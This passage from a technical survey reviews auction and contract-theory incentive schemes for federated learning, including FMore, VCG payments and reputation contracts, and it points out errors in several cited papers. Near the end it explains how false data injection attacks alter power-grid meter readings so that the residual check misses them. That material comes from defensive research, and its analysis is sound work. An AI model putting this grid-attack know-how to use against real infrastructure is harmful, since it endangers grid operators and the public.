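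*FMore* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction for edge devices that ranks bids on both quality and price, because the cheapest device may have little data or a slow connection. Edge devices are small servers, gateways, laptops and sensors that process data close to where they collect it.

### A round of FMore

FMore holds a new auction before every round of training.

1. The coordinator announces a scoring rule, $S(q, p) = s(q_1, \dots, q_m) - p$. Each $q$ is the amount of one resource, such as training records, processor speed or bandwidth, and $p$ is the price the device asks.
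2. Each device decides what to offer and at what price, and sends a sealed bid that only the coordinator sees. It can also stay out.
3. The coordinator ranks the bids by score and picks the top $K$.
4. The winners train the model and upload their updates, which the coordinator averages as in ordinary federated learning.

Devices learn what the coordinator values from the function $s$. A weighted sum suits resources that can replace one another, such as two kinds of processor. If data are useless without the bandwidth to send updates, the coordinator can score the smaller of the two amounts. It can also raise each amount to a power and multiply the results. If data and bandwidth cost the same per unit, giving data twice the exponent leads devices to offer twice as much data as bandwidth.

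Devices can change their bids from round to round. In an example with five devices and three winners, one device offers 3,500 records and 75 Mb of bandwidth for 0.18 and loses the first round. It then offers 4,000 records and 80 Mb for 0.15 and comes first.

### What a device should bid

A device chooses both quality and price, and the form of the score lets it choose quality first. If an improvement in quality adds more to $s$ than to the device's cost, the device can raise its price by more than the extra cost without changing its score. It should therefore offer the bundle $q$ that maximises $s(q) - c(q, \theta)$, where $c$ is its cost and $\theta$ is its type, which is higher for devices with higher costs. The number of rivals doesn't affect this choice.

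Rivals do affect the price. FMore normally pays winners what they asked, so a device that asks only for its cost earns nothing. Asking for more raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of it. For an auction with one winner, Zeng and colleagues take the equilibrium price from earlier work by the economist Yeon-Koo Che:

$$p(\theta) = c(q(\theta), \theta) + \int_{\theta}^{\bar\theta} c_\theta(q(t), t)\left(\frac{1 - F(t)}{1 - F(\theta)}\right)^{N-1} dt$$

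The first term is the device's cost and the second is its markup, or information rent. Here $N$ is the number of devices, $F(t)$ is the share of devices with a type below $t$, $\bar\theta$ is the highest possible type, and $c_\theta$ is the rate at which cost rises with type. The fraction raised to the power $N-1$ is the chance that all rivals have types above $t$, given that all are above $\theta$.

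For example, let $s(q) = 5\sqrt{q}$ and $c = \theta q$, with types spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A device with the lowest type, 0.5, offers $q = 25$ at a cost of 12.5. It adds a markup of 3.84 against one rival and 1.91 against four. For any number of winners, more rivals reduce the markup, which helps the coordinator, while more winners let devices ask for more.

This strategy is optimal only under several assumptions. Each device's type must be independent of the others' and come from the same distribution, which every owner knows from past data. The owners must be rational and expect their rivals to follow the same strategy. Zeng and colleagues also exclude collusion and bidding under false names. These conditions may not hold for infrastructure. The costs of gateways on the same electricity tariff rise and fall together, and a single company may own thousands of the meters entered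 as competing bidders.

The extension to several winners also contains a mistake. A device wins one of the $K$ places if at most $K-1$ rivals score higher, so its probability of winning has to count every set of rivals that could do so. The published formula leaves out this count, so its prices are generally not an equilibrium when there is more than one winner. The mistake does not affect the choice of quality, and it probably does not affect the ranking either, as long as every device uses the same formula and lower costs still lead to higher scores.

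### A second-score auction with four bidders

FMore can also run as a second-score auction, which pays each winning device the highest price it could have asked and still matched the best losing score. Devices do not need to estimate their rivals' costs in this format because their own price does not determine their payment.

Suppose four devices compete for two places, and each bid's score is $5\sqrt{q} - p$. Each device offers a fixed quality $q$ at a price $p$ equal to its cost of providing that quality.

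| Device | Quality $q$ | Price asked $p$ | $5\sqrt{q}$ | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 10 | 9 | none |
| C | 25 | 17 | 25 | 8 | none |

A and B win. C offers the best quality but loses because its asking price is too high. The best losing score is D's 9, so A receives 20 − 9 = 11 and B receives 15 − 9 = 6. Their profits are 3 and 1.

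B cannot gain by overstating its cost. If it asks 5.90, its score is 9.1, and it still wins and receives 6. If it asks 6.50, its score falls to 8.5, D takes its place, and B loses its profit of 1. Understating a cost doesn't help either. C could win by asking 14, which would raise its score to 11, but B's 10 would then be the best losing score. C would receive 25 − 10 = 15, which is 2 less than its cost of 17.

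These payments follow the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which pays each winner its stated cost plus the amount it adds to the total surplus. The two winning scores add up to 22 with B and would add up to 21 without it, so B receives its stated cost of 5 plus 1, or 6.

The argument assumes that each device is a separate bidder. If one company owned both A and D, it could withdraw D. The best losing score would then be C's 8, and A would receive 12 instead of 11.

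### Quality that nobody checks

Now suppose D, whose true quality is 4, claims 16. Its score rises from 9 to 19, and it wins alongside A while B drops out. The best losing score is now B's 10, so D receives 20 − 10 = 10 for work that costs it 1. The coordinator also pays A 10, for a total of 20. The quality it was promised is worth 40, but the quality it gets is worth 30. It therefore gains 10, compared with 18 when everyone was honest.

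Paying winners what they asked would not prevent this, because D could claim 16, ask 9 and still win with a score of 11. In both versions, a device can raise its score at no cost by overstating its quality.

Zeng and colleagues call FMore incentive compatible, but their proof covers only a device that understates its quality while asking the same price, which gains nothing because its score falls. To deal with exaggeration, they assume that devices will provide what they bid and suggest blacklisting those that don't. A blacklist works only if the coordinator can detect the shortfall. Slow processors and poor connections will cause late updates, but training on fewer records than promised is hidden effort, which is much harder to detect. The pseudocode also has the coordinator send payment with the model, before the device does any training, although the text puts payment afterwards.

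Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, list FMore among the schemes that pay participants based on the data and bandwidth they report having. They argue that a rational participant's dominant strategy under such schemes is to report the best possible result and skip the training. They add that secure hardware that certifies what a device has done might solve the problem, but may be impractical on phones and sensors.

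### What FMore's experiments measured

Zeng and colleagues first simulated 100 devices, of which 20 won each round. The devices held uneven shares of four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 200,000 HuffPost headlines. Each device's score was its number of records times the share of the data categories it held, minus its price. One baseline chose 20 devices at random each round, as in ordinary federated learning, and another kept the same devices throughout.

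| Dataset | Target accuracy | Reduction in training rounds compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 45% |
| HuffPost headlines | 46% | 68% |

Zeng and colleagues report an average reduction of 51.3%. They also report a 28% accuracy gain for the headline model. After 20 rounds, that model reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 40.6% when the devices were fixed.

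They then ran FMore on a cluster of 31 computers with a separate coordinator, scoring each computer on its computing power, bandwidth and data size. On CIFAR-10, FMore reached 50% accuracy in 8 rounds and 428 seconds, while random selection took almost 17 rounds and 1,553 seconds. After 20 rounds FMore's accuracy was 59.9%, which the paper describes as an improvement of 44.9%. If that is a relative gain, random selection had fallen from 50% to about 41% in the last three rounds. Random selection's accuracy fluctuated a lot, so the gap depends on the round, and the time to reach 50% is probably the better comparison.

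These large gains come from choosing devices with more data, more varied data and faster hardware. A coordinator that knew each device's true data and hardware figures could have picked the same kind of devices without an auction. Isolating the effect of bidding would have required a baseline that selected devices on quality and ignored price. The coordinator also had no spending limit, and Zeng and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

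Every device in these experiments followed fixed instructions. The simulated devices submitted the equilibrium bid they calculated. The computers in the cluster drew their resources at random each round, and none claimed resources it didn't have. The results therefore show how much FMore speeds up training when bids are accurate, but not whether owners would bid accurately.

The scoring rule also puts devices that record rare events at a disadvantage. A sensor with a few records of one unusual fault would score badly because its dataset is small and covers few categories. A variant of FMore gives low-scoring devices a chance by going down the ranking and admitting each device with a set probability $\psi$ until all the places are full. Zeng and colleagues found that this helped when every device had very little data, because always choosing the same winners led to overfitting. However, the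 randomness slowed training. With $\psi = 0.3$, the model reached only 85% accuracy, a level it had reached by the 11th round with $\psi = 0.9$.

### Bidding for room on a cellular network

In FMore, the coordinator can choose any $K$ devices. On a cellular network, the winners also have to share radio channels and antennas, so accepting one phone that needs many of them may mean rejecting two that need fewer. *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents an auction for this case. A phone can submit several bids, but at most one can win. Each bid lists the channels and antennas the phone needs, how accurately it will solve its local training problem, and its cost, which the phone calculates from the energy needed to finish on time.

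Finding the best combination of bids is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known. The VCG rule guarantees honest bidding only if the coordinator finds the best combination, so Le and colleagues use a faster, approximate method instead. The base station, acting as coordinator, subtracts each bid's stated cost from its value and divides the result by the network resources the bid would use. It accepts bids in descending order of this ratio until the next one would need more resources than remain.

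Winners receive the highest amount they could have asked for without losing their place. Suppose a bid is worth 10 to the base station, costs the phone 4 and uses 2 units of network capacity, so its ratio is (10 − 4) / 2 = 3. If the best losing bid has a ratio of 2, the phone receives 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. It would still win if it asked for anything below 6, and asking for less wouldn't change the payment.

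As in FMore, this protects the coordinator against overstated costs but not against overstated quality. The payment rises one for one with the value of the accuracy stated in the phone's bid, and the auction doesn't check whether the phone achieves that accuracy. The formulas also treat accuracy inconsistently. Le and colleagues define their accuracy number so that a smaller value means a better solution, but they give bids more credit for a larger one, so the auction, taken literally, rewards poor training.

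Le and colleagues simulated 10 to 50 phones competing for 100 channels and 100 antennas. The auction produced a combined surplus 400% higher than that of a scheme with fixed prices that served phones in order of arrival, and its surplus remained higher when the researchers varied the fixed price. The fixed-price scheme admitted more phones and used more of the network, but the phones it admitted were worth less. All the simulated phones reported truthfully. The researchers trained no model, so the surplus comes entirely from their formula for what each bid is worth.

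The main alternative to bidding is a contract menu. Both auction papers describe letting devices propose any bundle as an advantage over menus, but the coordinator then has to rely on what the devices report about themselves.

### Budgets, reputations and deposits

More recent designs add the spending limit that FMore lacks and try to rely less on bidders' claims. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaces claimed quality with a reputation that the coordinator calculates from a device's earlier work, and bidders state only their costs. It also allows several buyers, who may pool their budgets, and limits how many devices a buyer can take from the same group, such as devices with the same data source.

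With a pooled budget, the coordinator sorts devices by price per point of reputation, lowest first, and keeps adding them as long as it could afford to pay everyone at the latest device's rate. Suppose the budget is €16 and three devices with reputations of 10, 8 and 5 ask €5, €6 and €5. Their rates are €0.50, €0.75 and €1.00 per point. Paying the first two at €0.75 would cost €13.50, but paying all three at €1.00 would cost €23, so only the first two win. Their rate per point is the lower of the third device's €1.00 and the €16 budget divided by their 18 points, which is about €0.89. They receive €8.89 and €7.11, which uses the whole budget.

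Liu and colleagues prove that devices do best by stating their true costs and that spending never exceeds the budget. To guarantee this, the coordinator may have to buy less than it could if it knew every device's costs. When the highest reputation is twice the lowest, it may get as little as a quarter of the total reputation it could get with that knowledge.

The tests used 120 simulated devices, each holding 2,000 images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 0% and 60% of the labels wrong. Devices with cleaner data generally had higher costs, so a buyer that looked only at price would have ended up with the worst data. The devices' reputations came from ten earlier training tasks. Average model accuracy was about 57% higher than under two simpler schemes, one of which offered each device a random price. The tests measured only total reputation and model accuracy, so they don't show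 what a device could gain by bidding falsely.

A reputation is harder to fake than a claim, but it describes past work, so a newly installed sensor has no record to judge. The proof also treats reputation as fixed, so it doesn't cover a device that trains carefully for ten tasks and then stops making an effort.

*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to self-reports but makes them harder to exploit. The bidders are vehicles, which report how many records they hold in each category. The coordinator keeps a running count of the data the model has already learned from and gives more credit for categories the model has seen less of. It gives less credit to vehicles that have won often, which helps those with small but unusual datasets. Winners pay a deposit to discourage them from dropping out before delivering an update.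 Payments follow the VCG approach.

Tan and colleagues argue that a vehicle cannot profit much from lying because it doesn't know what the others hold or who won the previous round, so it cannot predict which categories will be in demand. This is plausible for ordinary road scenes. On a power grid, everyone knows that records of faults and attacks are scarce, so a dishonest bidder would know what to claim. Bidding honestly would also require a utility to tell the coordinator how many such events it had recorded, which it may be reluctant to do.

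The scheme reportedly improved accuracy by 2% to 61% over other selection methods and reached its target accuracy in 20% to 75% of the rounds those methods needed. The claim that it encourages truthful bidding rests on a mathematical proof.

*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) sets out an auction in which participants sell their privacy. Each participant reports how much it values its privacy and how much privacy loss it will accept, and its cost is the product of the two. Because a participant could lie about either number, the design requires that reporting both truthfully be the best strategy. It also requires total spending to stay within a limit.

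None of these auctions makes payment depend on the update a winner sends. A coordinator with trustworthy test data could add that condition. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the coordinator pays a fixed reward only for updates whose error on its own data falls below a threshold.

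## Contract menus for devices whose data quality is hidden

In a contract menu, the coordinator sets the terms, whereas in an auction the devices propose their own. The coordinator doesn't have to ask devices how good their data are, but it must know in advance which types of device exist and how common each type is.

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a contract menu for phones and other mobile devices whose data quality is hidden.

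### Paying for processor speed

Each offer pairs a processor speed, $f$, with a reward, $R$. The coordinator pays for speed because it wants each round to finish early. A device's hidden type is the quality of its data.

Data quality affects how many times a device has to go through its records to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Kang and colleagues set this number of passes at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the quality of the data on a scale from 0 to 1. By this formula, a device with a quality of 0.2 needs about 19 times as many passes as one with a quality of 0.92. The type is $\theta = \psi/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\psi$ is a constant, so higher types have better data. A device's payoff is

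$$R - \frac{\psi}{\theta}\,\zeta c s f^2 - E^{\text{com}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of records, $c$ is the number of processor cycles per record, $\zeta$ is a property of the chip, and $E^{\text{com}}$ is the energy needed to send the update. The middle term is the number of passes times the energy used in each. A device with better data uses less energy at any given speed, so not knowing its data quality has the same effect as not knowing its energy use.

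This holds only if devices with poor data make the extra passes. A device that skipped them would have the same costs as one with good data and could take the best-paid offer. The coordinator can see how long a device took, but that is weak evidence of what it did, because training on half the records at half the speed takes just as long and uses an eighth of the energy. Kang and colleagues propose blacklisting devices that misbehave and withholding their payment, but they include no test for detecting misbehavior.

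### From a hundred conditions to ten

Kang and colleagues' simulations use ten types. For each type, individual rationality adds one condition and incentive compatibility adds nine, one for each of the other offers. That makes 100 conditions, but most follow from the rest.

Let $x_i$ be the energy per pass that offer $i$ requires, and let $k_i = \psi/\theta_i$ be the number of passes type $i$ needs. Type 1 has the worst data and the highest $k$. The steps below omit the cost of sending an update because it is the same for every device.

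1. Better types contribute at least as much. If types $i$ and $j$ each prefer their own offer, then $R_i - k_i x_i \ge R_j - k_i x_j$ and $R_j - k_j x_j \ge R_i - k_j x_i$. Adding these gives $(k_j - k_i)(x_i - x_j) \ge 0$, so the type with the lower cost must have the larger contribution, or an equal one.
2. The coordinator needs to check individual rationality only for type 1. Any better type could take type 1's offer and do the same work at a lower cost, so if type 1 doesn't lose by joining, nobody does.
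3. Only neighbouring offers matter. If moving up from offer 1 to offer 2 is worth the cost to type 2, it is also worth it to type 3, whose costs are lower. A type 3 device that prefers its own offer to offer 2 therefore also prefers it to offer 1.
4. The coordinator cuts every reward as far as the remaining conditions allow. Type 1 receives exactly its cost, and each better type receives just enough to make it indifferent between its own offer and the one below:

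$$R_1 = k_1 x_1, \qquad R_i = R_{i-1} + k_i\,(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

At these rewards, no type gains by taking a higher offer, because the extra work would cost it more than the extra pay. This leaves ten equations and the requirement that contributions never fall as quality rises. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work for the proofs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) write out each step for a similar contract in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*.

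A line in Kang and colleagues' simplified problem sets every type's payoff to zero. Together with the equations for neighbouring types, this would force all types except the best to contribute nothing. The line is probably a misprint, because their reward formula sets only type 1's payoff to zero.

### An example with two types

Suppose half the devices are efficient, with a cost of 1 per unit of data, and half are inefficient, with a cost of 2. The coordinator values $q$ units of data from a device of either type at $10\sqrt{q}$.

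A coordinator that knows each device's type pays it exactly its cost and buys until the value of one more unit equals the cost of that unit, $5/\sqrt{q} = c$. It pays an efficient device 25 for 25 units and an inefficient one 12.50 for 6.25 units.

If the coordinator made the same two offers without knowing each device's type, every efficient device would take the smaller one. It would earn 12.50 for work that costs it 6.25, while the larger offer would give it no profit. The coordinator could fix this by paying 31.25 for the 25 units in the larger offer, but it does better by also making the smaller offer less attractive.

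Let $q_1$ be the amount in the smaller offer and $q_2$ the amount in the larger one. By the equations above, the coordinator pays $2q_1$ for the smaller offer and $q_2 + q_1$ for the larger one. Its average gain per device is

$$\tfrac12\left(10\sqrt{q_2} - q_2 - q_1\right) + \tfrac12\left(10\sqrt{q_1} - 2q_1\right)$$

Each unit in the smaller offer now effectively costs the coordinator 3, because it pays 2 to the inefficient device and 1 in additional information rent to an efficient one. The coordinator therefore increases the smaller offer only until $5/\sqrt{q_1} = 3$, which gives $q_1 = 2.78$. The larger offer stays at 25 units because no inefficient device would choose it.

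| Arrangement | Efficient device: data, payment | Inefficient device: data, payment | Coordinator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known | 25, 25.00 | 6.25, 12.50 | 18.75 |
| Types hidden, same amounts of data | 25, 31.25 | 6.25, 12.50 | 15.63 |
| Types hidden, best menu | 25, 27.78 | 2.78, 5.56 | 16.67 |

Under the best menu, an efficient device keeps a rent of 2.78. Hidden types reduce the coordinator's average gain by 2.08 per device. Of this, 1.39 goes to devices as rent, and the other 0.69 is surplus lost because inefficient devices supply less data.

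The coordinator buys 56% less from inefficient devices, even though each unit of their data is worth as much as a unit from an efficient device. The reduction grows as inefficient devices become rarer. If 90% of devices were efficient, the coordinator would buy only 0.21 units from each inefficient device. A small utility that labels its fault records by hand could have valuable data but high costs. The coordinator would then buy very little of its data, to stop larger utilities from choosing the offer meant for the small one.

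### What the simulations measured

Kang and colleagues simulated 100 devices with images of handwritten digits, and each device was equally likely to be any of ten types. They calculated what types 2, 4, 6 and 8 would earn from different offers. Each type earned the most from the offer designed for it, and none lost by joining. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show what real owners would choose, because the simulated devices had exactly the costs the menu assumed.

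The coordinator's profit fell when the researchers lowered the quality of the best data in the pool from 98% to 78%. The coordinator earned more with the contract menu than in a leader-follower game, and Kang and colleagues say this is because the game gives devices more freedom to maximise their own payoffs. Some of the extra profit may therefore have come at the devices' expense.

The abstract mentions improved learning accuracy, but the results cover only profits and payoffs. The coordinator's profit formula includes the time each round takes and the rewards paid, but not the accuracy of the shared model.

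### Reputation as an entry requirement

In a companion paper, *Incentive Mechanism for Reliable Federated Learning* (2019), Kang and colleagues add a reputation score to the contract to attract devices with both good data and a good record. They report that the combination significantly improves accuracy. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) describes the reputation system and tests it without a contract menu.

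The coordinator records each device's contribution to each round as good or bad. It looks for updates that make the model worse and for training times too short for the amount of data. Secure hardware certifies the times. The coordinator then calculates a basic reputation score:

$$T = (1-u)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} + \gamma u$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers of good and bad rounds, $u$ is the chance that a transmission fails, and $\gamma$ sets how much of $u$ the coordinator counts in the device's favor. For example, with eight good rounds, two bad ones, $u = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the score is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. The full version gives recent rounds more weight and adds the opinions of other coordinators, which they store on a shared blockchain. A device can join only if its score is above a threshold.

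The researchers tested the system with ten devices and the same handwritten digits. Four devices had good data, four had poor data, and two were malicious, training on images with false labels. Accuracy was only 76.12% when the malicious devices falsified 90% of their labels and the poor data were about as uneven as a set with just two of the ten digits. The researchers reported that accuracy was 7.7% higher with only one malicious device.

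Raising the reputation threshold increased accuracy by keeping unreliable devices out. Kang and colleagues' detailed score gave the same accuracy as two simpler scores at thresholds above 0.45, and one of the simpler scores did better at low thresholds. They prefer their own score because they think that simpler one penalizes devices with good records too heavily for unintentional mistakes.

The devices followed a script in all these tests. One of them behaved well for six tasks and then trained on bad data 80% of the time. Its reputation fell as intended, but the test couldn't show whether the prospect of losing reputation would have made an owner behave better.

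The system could also treat honest infrastructure operators unfairly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their check for harmful updates works poorly when data differ between devices, as Nijsse and colleagues found with water plants. Newcomers start with a score of 0.5, so a coordinator with a higher threshold would exclude them unless another coordinator with a lower one let them build a record.

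If the coordinator combines reputation with the payments derived above, the lowest type receives exactly its cost and so loses nothing when a bad reputation keeps it out of later rounds. The threat of exclusion works only on devices that earn a rent, which are the ones with better data. To give the lowest type something to lose, the coordinator would have to raise its reward, and then raise every other reward by the same amount to keep the better types from switching offers.

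### Charging stations, vehicles and factories

*Federated Learning Meets Contract Theory* (Saputra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies federated learning and contract theory to electric vehicle charging stations, but nobody pays the stations for training. The stations train a shared model to forecast demand, and each then offers a contract to buy energy from the grid provider. The hidden type is the provider's capacity. The paper assumes that all stations take part in the training. It uses 65,601 charging records from 58 stations in Dundee.

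Saputra and colleagues report that federated learning improved forecasts by up to 24.63% over centralised methods. That figure compares the best federated version, which had an error of 5.76, with the weakest of seven methods, which had an error of 7.18. A centralised neural network, the most similar method, had an error of 5.86, so the gain over it was under 2%, and the contract did not contribute to either gain.

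The energy contract itself produced a combined payoff 9% below what the stations and provider could have achieved if the stations had known the provider's capacity, but up to 6% above the payoff from giving stations energy in proportion to their requests. Saputra and colleagues also report that a provider of type 10 does best with the offer designed for type 8. Unless this is a misprint, the menu isn't incentive compatible.

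In a later design, *Dynamic Federated Learning-Based Economic Framework for Internet-of-Vehicles* (Saputra, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), vehicles do receive payment for training. They offer contracts to the coordinator without knowing its budget, which is the hidden type. The coordinator chooses vehicles in busy areas with a record of good data, using an app on each vehicle to see its location and record. Data quality is therefore not hidden if owners agree to the monitoring and the app reports accurately.

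On British traffic and accident data, training converged up to 57% faster than with other federated methods. As with FMore, much of this gain may come from choosing better participants.

*Contract-based federated learning framework for intrusion detection system in internet of things* (Saputra, Putri and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to infrastructure security. Its contract rewards connected devices for training a shared detector of network attacks, on terms set by their local data. The system's payoff was up to 44% higher than under an incentive without contracts. The detector was up to 3% more accurate than one trained by a single device, but that comparison measures the benefit of training together. Measuring the contract's effect on accuracy would require comparing it with another way of recruiting devices.

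For industrial equipment, *IncEFL* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines a contract with a rule for choosing devices. It also assesses how widely the devices' model weights differ using the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much one distribution has to change to match another. A large difference might come from careless training or from a factory with unusual machines, so the coordinator would need other evidence before cutting a device's pay.

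Power companies have shown some interest too. Researchers from a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid co-wrote *An Incentivized Federated Learning Model Based on Contract Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023).

### Hidden data quality and hidden effort together

Tian and colleagues deal with hidden effort by tying payment to a test of the finished model. Each offer pairs a registration fee, $f$, with a reward, $R$. The device pays the fee first and gets the reward only if its model reaches a set accuracy on the coordinator's test data. Its payoff is

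$$\theta e R - f - \frac{c}{2}e^2$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much of the full range of possible data the device's records cover, $e$ is its effort between 0 and 1, and $\theta e$ is its chance of passing. The device's best choice is $e = \theta R/c$, so a larger reward increases effort, especially from devices with better data. Those devices are also more willing to pay a high fee for the chance of a high reward.

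Tian and colleagues set every type's reward equal to the full value the coordinator gets from a passing model, so the coordinator keeps only the fees. Their conditions imply this reward only for the best type. Lowering the reward for the other types would let the coordinator charge better types a higher fee, just as a smaller offer to inefficient devices reduced the rent in the two-type example. With the ten equally common types in the experiment, the lowest type's reward should be about 10% below the published value.

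The fee also makes participation risky. In the digit experiment's settings, the lowest type has a $\theta$ of 0.79 and an effort of 0.279, so it would pass only 22% of the time and lose its fee in the other rounds. The reward compensates for this on average, but a small utility may not want to pay a fee it will usually lose.

Passing also depends heavily on the test data. Models that were 93% accurate on a device's own data reached only 46% on the coordinator's test, so Tian and colleagues set the pass marks between 23% and 41%. Their scheme, which gives better-paid devices more weight in the average, produced a more accurate model than two alternatives in a single round of training. The researchers set effort at the levels their theory predicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort owners would make.

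Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain-based Secure and Truthful Entity Participation Scheme in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, also address hidden types and hidden effort in one contract. Each offer sets a payment and a minimum effective contribution, and the payment formula again relies on binding conditions for the lowest type and for neighbouring types. If a limited budget disrupts the required order, in which better types contribute more, the coordinator gives several types the same offer, which economists call bunching. A committee of participants chosen by reputation audits the work and settles payments, and the blockchain stores only essential transaction records.

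In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a participant did best by revealing its true type and making some effort. The simulations check the model's payoffs, but a real committee would still need a way to measure effective contributions without seeing the data.

### How the coordinator learns the types

Kang and colleagues assume that the coordinator knows how common each type is from "previous observations". A phone company might have enough past tasks to estimate this. A coordinator with five utilities has too few participants for a reliable estimate, and might do better to inspect their costs and negotiate with each one.

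A coordinator that learns from past choices also changes the devices' incentives. In the two-type example, an efficient device that takes the larger offer reveals its type, so the coordinator could next offer it 25 for 25 units and keep the rent. The device earns 2.78 from either offer in the first round, so even a small expected loss later would make it take the smaller one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The coordinator can avoid it by committing to the same menu for several rounds, but then it can't use what it learns to lower its payments.

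The table below shows what happens if the coordinator uses the menu from the two-type example but is wrong about the devices. The last column gives the average gain it could have made with a menu designed for the true situation.

| True situation | Gain with the coordinator's menu | Gain with the right menu |
|---|---|---|
| As the coordinator believes | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| Only 10% of devices are efficient | 12.22 | 13.16 |
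| 90% of devices are efficient | 21.11 | 22.73 |
| All costs are 10% lower | 16.67 | 18.52 |
| All costs are 10% higher | 5.56 | 15.15 |

If the coordinator misjudges how common each device type is, it loses about 7% of its possible gain. Every device still picks the offer meant for it, because its choice depends only on its own costs.

Underestimating costs does far more damage. The conditions that hold payments down leave no margin for error, so if costs are 10% higher than estimated, inefficient devices stay out and efficient ones switch to the smaller offer. The average contribution falls from 13.89 units to 1.39. Wang and colleagues report that their scheme is robust to parameter changes, but the example shows that robustness can depend on which parameter changes and in which direction.

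A coordinator unsure of the costs should therefore estimate them high, as with accuracy shaping. If it designed the menu for costs of 1.1 and 2.2 when the true costs were 1 and 2, every device would still choose the offer meant for it, and the coordinator's gain would be 15.15, or 9% below the best possible.

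## A contract for detecting false data in a power grid

*Incentive Edge-Based Federated Learning for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2022) applies a contract to detecting power-grid meter readings that an attacker has falsified. The coordinator is a company that provides attack detection, and the participants own grid measurements. Lin and colleagues assume that the coordinator knows every owner's type, so it can pay each owner exactly that owner's cost without offering a menu that makes owners reveal their types.

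In simulations, ten paid owners learned a good model of the grid. Two simpler arrangements failed, but they had far less data, which is enough to explain the failure.

### How false readings can pass the usual check

A control center receives readings from meters around the grid, such as the power flowing along a line. It uses them to estimate the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Engineers call this calculation state estimation. Differences between the angles determine how power flows, and control center staff rely on the estimates when they decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output.

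Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a simplified linear model of the grid, as do Lin and colleagues:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ the list of voltage angles and $e$ the meters' random errors. The measurement matrix, $H$, gives the effect of each angle on each reading. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. There are usually more readings than angles, so no set of angles fits every reading exactly. The control center chooses the angles $\hat x$ that fit best, giving more weight to more accurate meters.

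It then calculates what the meters should have shown, $H\hat x$, and subtracts this from the actual readings to get the residual. In the residual test, a residual above a set threshold means that some readings are probably wrong.

Suppose there is one unknown angle, $x$, and two equally accurate meters that should read $10x$ and $20x$. If the true value of $x$ is 1, they read 10 and 20. An attacker who adds 5 to the first reading changes the best estimate of $x$ to 1.1. The meters should then have shown 11 and 22, so the residuals are 4 and −2, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker also adds 10 to the second reading, both residuals are zero, because 15 and 30 fit an angle of 1.5.

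Liu and colleagues call this a false data injection attack. To shift the estimated angles by any chosen amounts $\delta$, the attacker adds $H\delta$ to the readings. The residual stays the same:

$$(z + H\delta) - H(\hat x + \delta) = z - H\hat x$$

In simulations on a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, changing 10 meters was usually enough to shift one chosen angle by a chosen amount. The attacker also has to know $H$, which is difficult because $H$ changes often and normally only control centers have the current version. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something odd even when the data pass the test.

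### Hiding the matrix

A grid operator can make $H$ harder to learn by deliberately changing it with D-FACTS devices, small devices on power lines that can alter the lines' electrical properties. An attacker who still uses the old matrix then leaves a residual. Li, Xiao and colleagues prove in *On Feasibility and Limitations of Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* that changing $H$ this way can expose attacks on any bus with more than one line, but only if the lines with devices link all the buses together. It cannot expose attacks on a bus with a single line.

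Lin and colleagues argue that the changes also hide $H$ from the company that runs the residual test. The company could work out $H$ from records of voltage angles and power, but these belong to several owners that don't want to hand them over. Each owner has too few records to work out $H$ alone, so they learn it together through federated learning.

This problem doesn't arise in Li and colleagues' procedure, where the defender switches on the devices, updates $H$ by the known change and runs the test. Learning the matrix from data makes sense if the detection company is separate from the grid operator and the operator won't share its settings, or if the operator's own records of the grid are unreliable.

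During training, each owner keeps its own estimate of $H$. In every round, it adjusts the estimate to fit its records better and moves it closer to the estimates of the owners it is connected to, until they all agree. There is no central averaging step. Lin and colleagues say that exchanging only model parameters keeps $H$ from attackers, but here the parameters are estimates of $H$. An attacker who intercepted them late in training would have most of what it needs for an attack that passes the test. Encryption could stop an eavesdropper, but a malicious participant would receive the matrix as part of the training.

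Lin and colleagues tested this kind of leak only for a centralized system. They assumed that attackers could use the records sent to the center to learn $H$. Residuals were then between 0 and 0.3 with or without an attack, so the test could not detect the attack. They assumed that attackers on the federated system learned nothing, and concluded that the federated system was safer.

### A reward equal to cost

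An owner's cost is $c_i s_i Q_i$, where $s_i$ is the number of records it uses, $Q_i$ is their quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c_i$ is its cost per record of full quality. An owner joins if the reward covers this cost.

Lin and colleagues describe the problem on two levels. At the upper level, the coordinator sets a time limit for each round, the amount and quality of data it wants, and the reward. It aims to minimize a weighted sum of the model's error and its payments:

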